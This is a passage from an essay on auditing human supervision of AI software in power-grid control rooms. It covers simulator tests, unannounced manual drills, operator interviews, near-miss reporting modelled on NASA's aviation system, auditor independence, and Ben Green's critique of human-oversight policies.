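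People in a simulator know they are being tested, so they probably do better there than in their normal work. A bad result is therefore strong evidence that supervision has failed, while a good one is weaker evidence that it works. The planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the software really makes. Catching sixty forecasts of negative demand would show only that the operators notice obvious errors.

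### A drill on a day the company didn't choose

An operator may spot every error and still be unable to run the service without the software. A drill measures how well operators can run it manually. The company shouldn't choose the date, because it would tend to pick a day when its best people were at work. A drill on a quiet weekday morning would have missed the problem NATS had on a public holiday, when a key engineer was at home.

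A few senior people should know about an unannounced drill in advance, even though the shift doesn't, so that they can cancel it if the weather worsens or a power station fails. The auditor might start by withdrawing a forecast or a recommendation tool for a few hours when reserves are ample. For software that controls equipment directly, she could begin in a simulator and then run the drill in one small district, with engineers already at the substations in case something goes wrong.

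The auditor should time how long people take to notice the problem and to reach the staff and equipment they need, and measure how much work they then complete in an hour. She should also report passwords that don't work and phones that nobody answers, even if the shift copes. If an operator manages only by phoning a retired colleague, the company shouldn't count that colleague as part of its fallback.

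### Asking the people involved

Auditors can learn things from interviews that the logs don't record. An auditor might ask operators, without a manager in the room, when they last overruled the software and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody can remember a case, the auditor should ask what they would do if they disagreed with the software tonight. An operator who expects to spend the next morning justifying an override to managers has less discretion in practice than the procedure gives her.

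For household programmes, the auditor should watch people try to use the override. Some should be tenants or people who have never opened the app, since complaints often come from the most confident users. She could ask 20 drivers to make their cars charge immediately and record how many succeed within two minutes. She should also ask what they think will happen in an emergency. Before Xcel locked customers' thermostats in 2022, an auditor who asked this might have found that some customers didn't know the company could do so.

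Following up on an audit can take years. New York's commission can audit the management and operations of the larger utilities every five years. Its audit of NYSEG and RG&E began in 2016 and led to a report with 81 recommendations in early 2019, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Public Service Commission to audit NYSEG, Rochester Gas and Electric* (2023). The commission says the companies finished implementing the recommendations in March 2023, about seven years after the audit began.

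A supplier can rewrite its software several times in seven years, so an audit of AI needs shorter deadlines and a new test after any major update. The follow-up should also repeat the test the company failed. If operators caught only 20% of errors and the company responded with a training course, they should be tested in the simulator again to see whether the course helped, because a certificate would only show that they attended.

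### Learning from near misses

Most interventions happen between audits, so companies also need operators to report cases where the software nearly caused harm or where people nearly failed to stop it.

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early because of an ambiguous instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, soon set up a national reporting programme. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

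NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is confidential but not anonymous. Pilots, controllers and mechanics give their names so analysts can call back with questions. NASA removes the identifying details before it shares the report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A similar report for a control room should record:

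- what the software did or recommended, and which version was running;
- what made the operator suspicious, such as an alarm, a phone call or her own knowledge of the line;
- how much time was left when she noticed and when she acted;
- what she tried, and whether the software or equipment accepted it;
- what would probably have happened if she had done nothing;
- whether her intervention made anything worse.

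The last item is included because people can override good advice, and a collection of only successful interventions would make operators look better than they are. Reports of failed attempts to override a system are just as useful, because if three companies report that a charging controller reversed an operator's command at its next update, a fourth can test for that before buying the product.

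The number of reports is a poor measure of how often problems happen. NASA's reporting system is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or simply more trust in the system. Anonymity is also harder to protect in electricity than in aviation, because many countries have only one transmission company, whose staff could easily work out who was on shift during an incident. Pooling reports across countries and delaying their release would help, which is another reason to regret that the European Commission dropped its planned incident repository. The safety group the Commission now plans could still collect such reports if companies trusted it.

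### What can limit an auditor

Even a thorough auditor may see only part of the system, because the software often runs on a supplier's servers and the supplier may refuse to show how it works or whose devices it controls. Internal auditors told their institute that they found it hard to get enough evidence about how AI produces its outputs. A company can ask for audit rights, including access to logs and a test copy, when it signs the contract, but it has little leverage afterwards. A regulator may need a legal power to demand the same information from suppliers it doesn't license.

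Few people have all the skills an audit requires, so the team needs someone who can examine a machine-learning model and choose a fair sample, an experienced operator who can tell when a recommended switching plan would overload the next line, and someone who knows how to test people. Operators from another company could help judge the recommendations, provided that the two companies don't use the same software or share the same habits.

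Independent auditors are harder to find in a small industry. A company's internal auditors know its systems but depend on it for their jobs, while an outside consultant may hope to sell it fixes for the problems the audit finds. The regulator should choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice, and should decide which tests to run. The company can pay for the audit without being able to cancel the contract when it dislikes a result.

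A regulator must also be able to act on the findings. Ordering a return to manual operation could do more harm than leaving the software on. If a company's staff can handle only 8% of the normal work, as at NATS, the order would cut most of the service. The regulator therefore also needs smaller steps, such as freezing further automation, limiting how much demand the software may control, or requiring more staff until the company passes a drill. It can then reserve suspension for cases where it knows that people or simpler equipment can take over, or where leaving the software on is more dangerous than a reduced service.

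### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some say that officials must be free to disregard the software, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies give governments and suppliers a reason to use faulty software, since a person is supposedly there to correct it, and that this person can take the blame when something goes wrong.

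The argument concerns government decisions about people, such as whom to keep in jail before trial, where it is often unclear what the right answer was. Grid engineers can at least simulate whether a plan would have overloaded a line. They can also add relays and other checks on the software that don't depend on anyone's attention. But the argument applies fully to control room A, where the company could point to an operator who approves every decision, even though she misses 80% of errors. An audit could even strengthen the illusion of human control if the company passed an easy test and displayed the certificate.

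Green proposes that an organisation that wants to use an algorithm should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would review both claims before the organisation could go ahead. For a power company, this could mean relying on human checking only as far as tests support it. If operators catch 20% of errors, engineers should design the rest of the system as though the other 80% will get through. If the tool made 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, operators would miss 16. An independent check that stopped 90% of those would leave one or two, and the company could then decide whether that was tolerable enough to use the tool.

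The company should also stop claiming human oversight where there is none. An operator who watches a relay adds no control over it and only gives others someone to blame, so an auditor should examine the relay's settings and the process for changing them.

This answers Green's objection only where someone can measure the errors. Engineers can test in a simulator whether an operator would notice an overload, but they can't use one to determine whether software is right to disconnect one suburb before another. That choice needs the public review Green proposes. New York's inventories could give residents a starting point if the commission publishes enough of them to show which programs make such choices.
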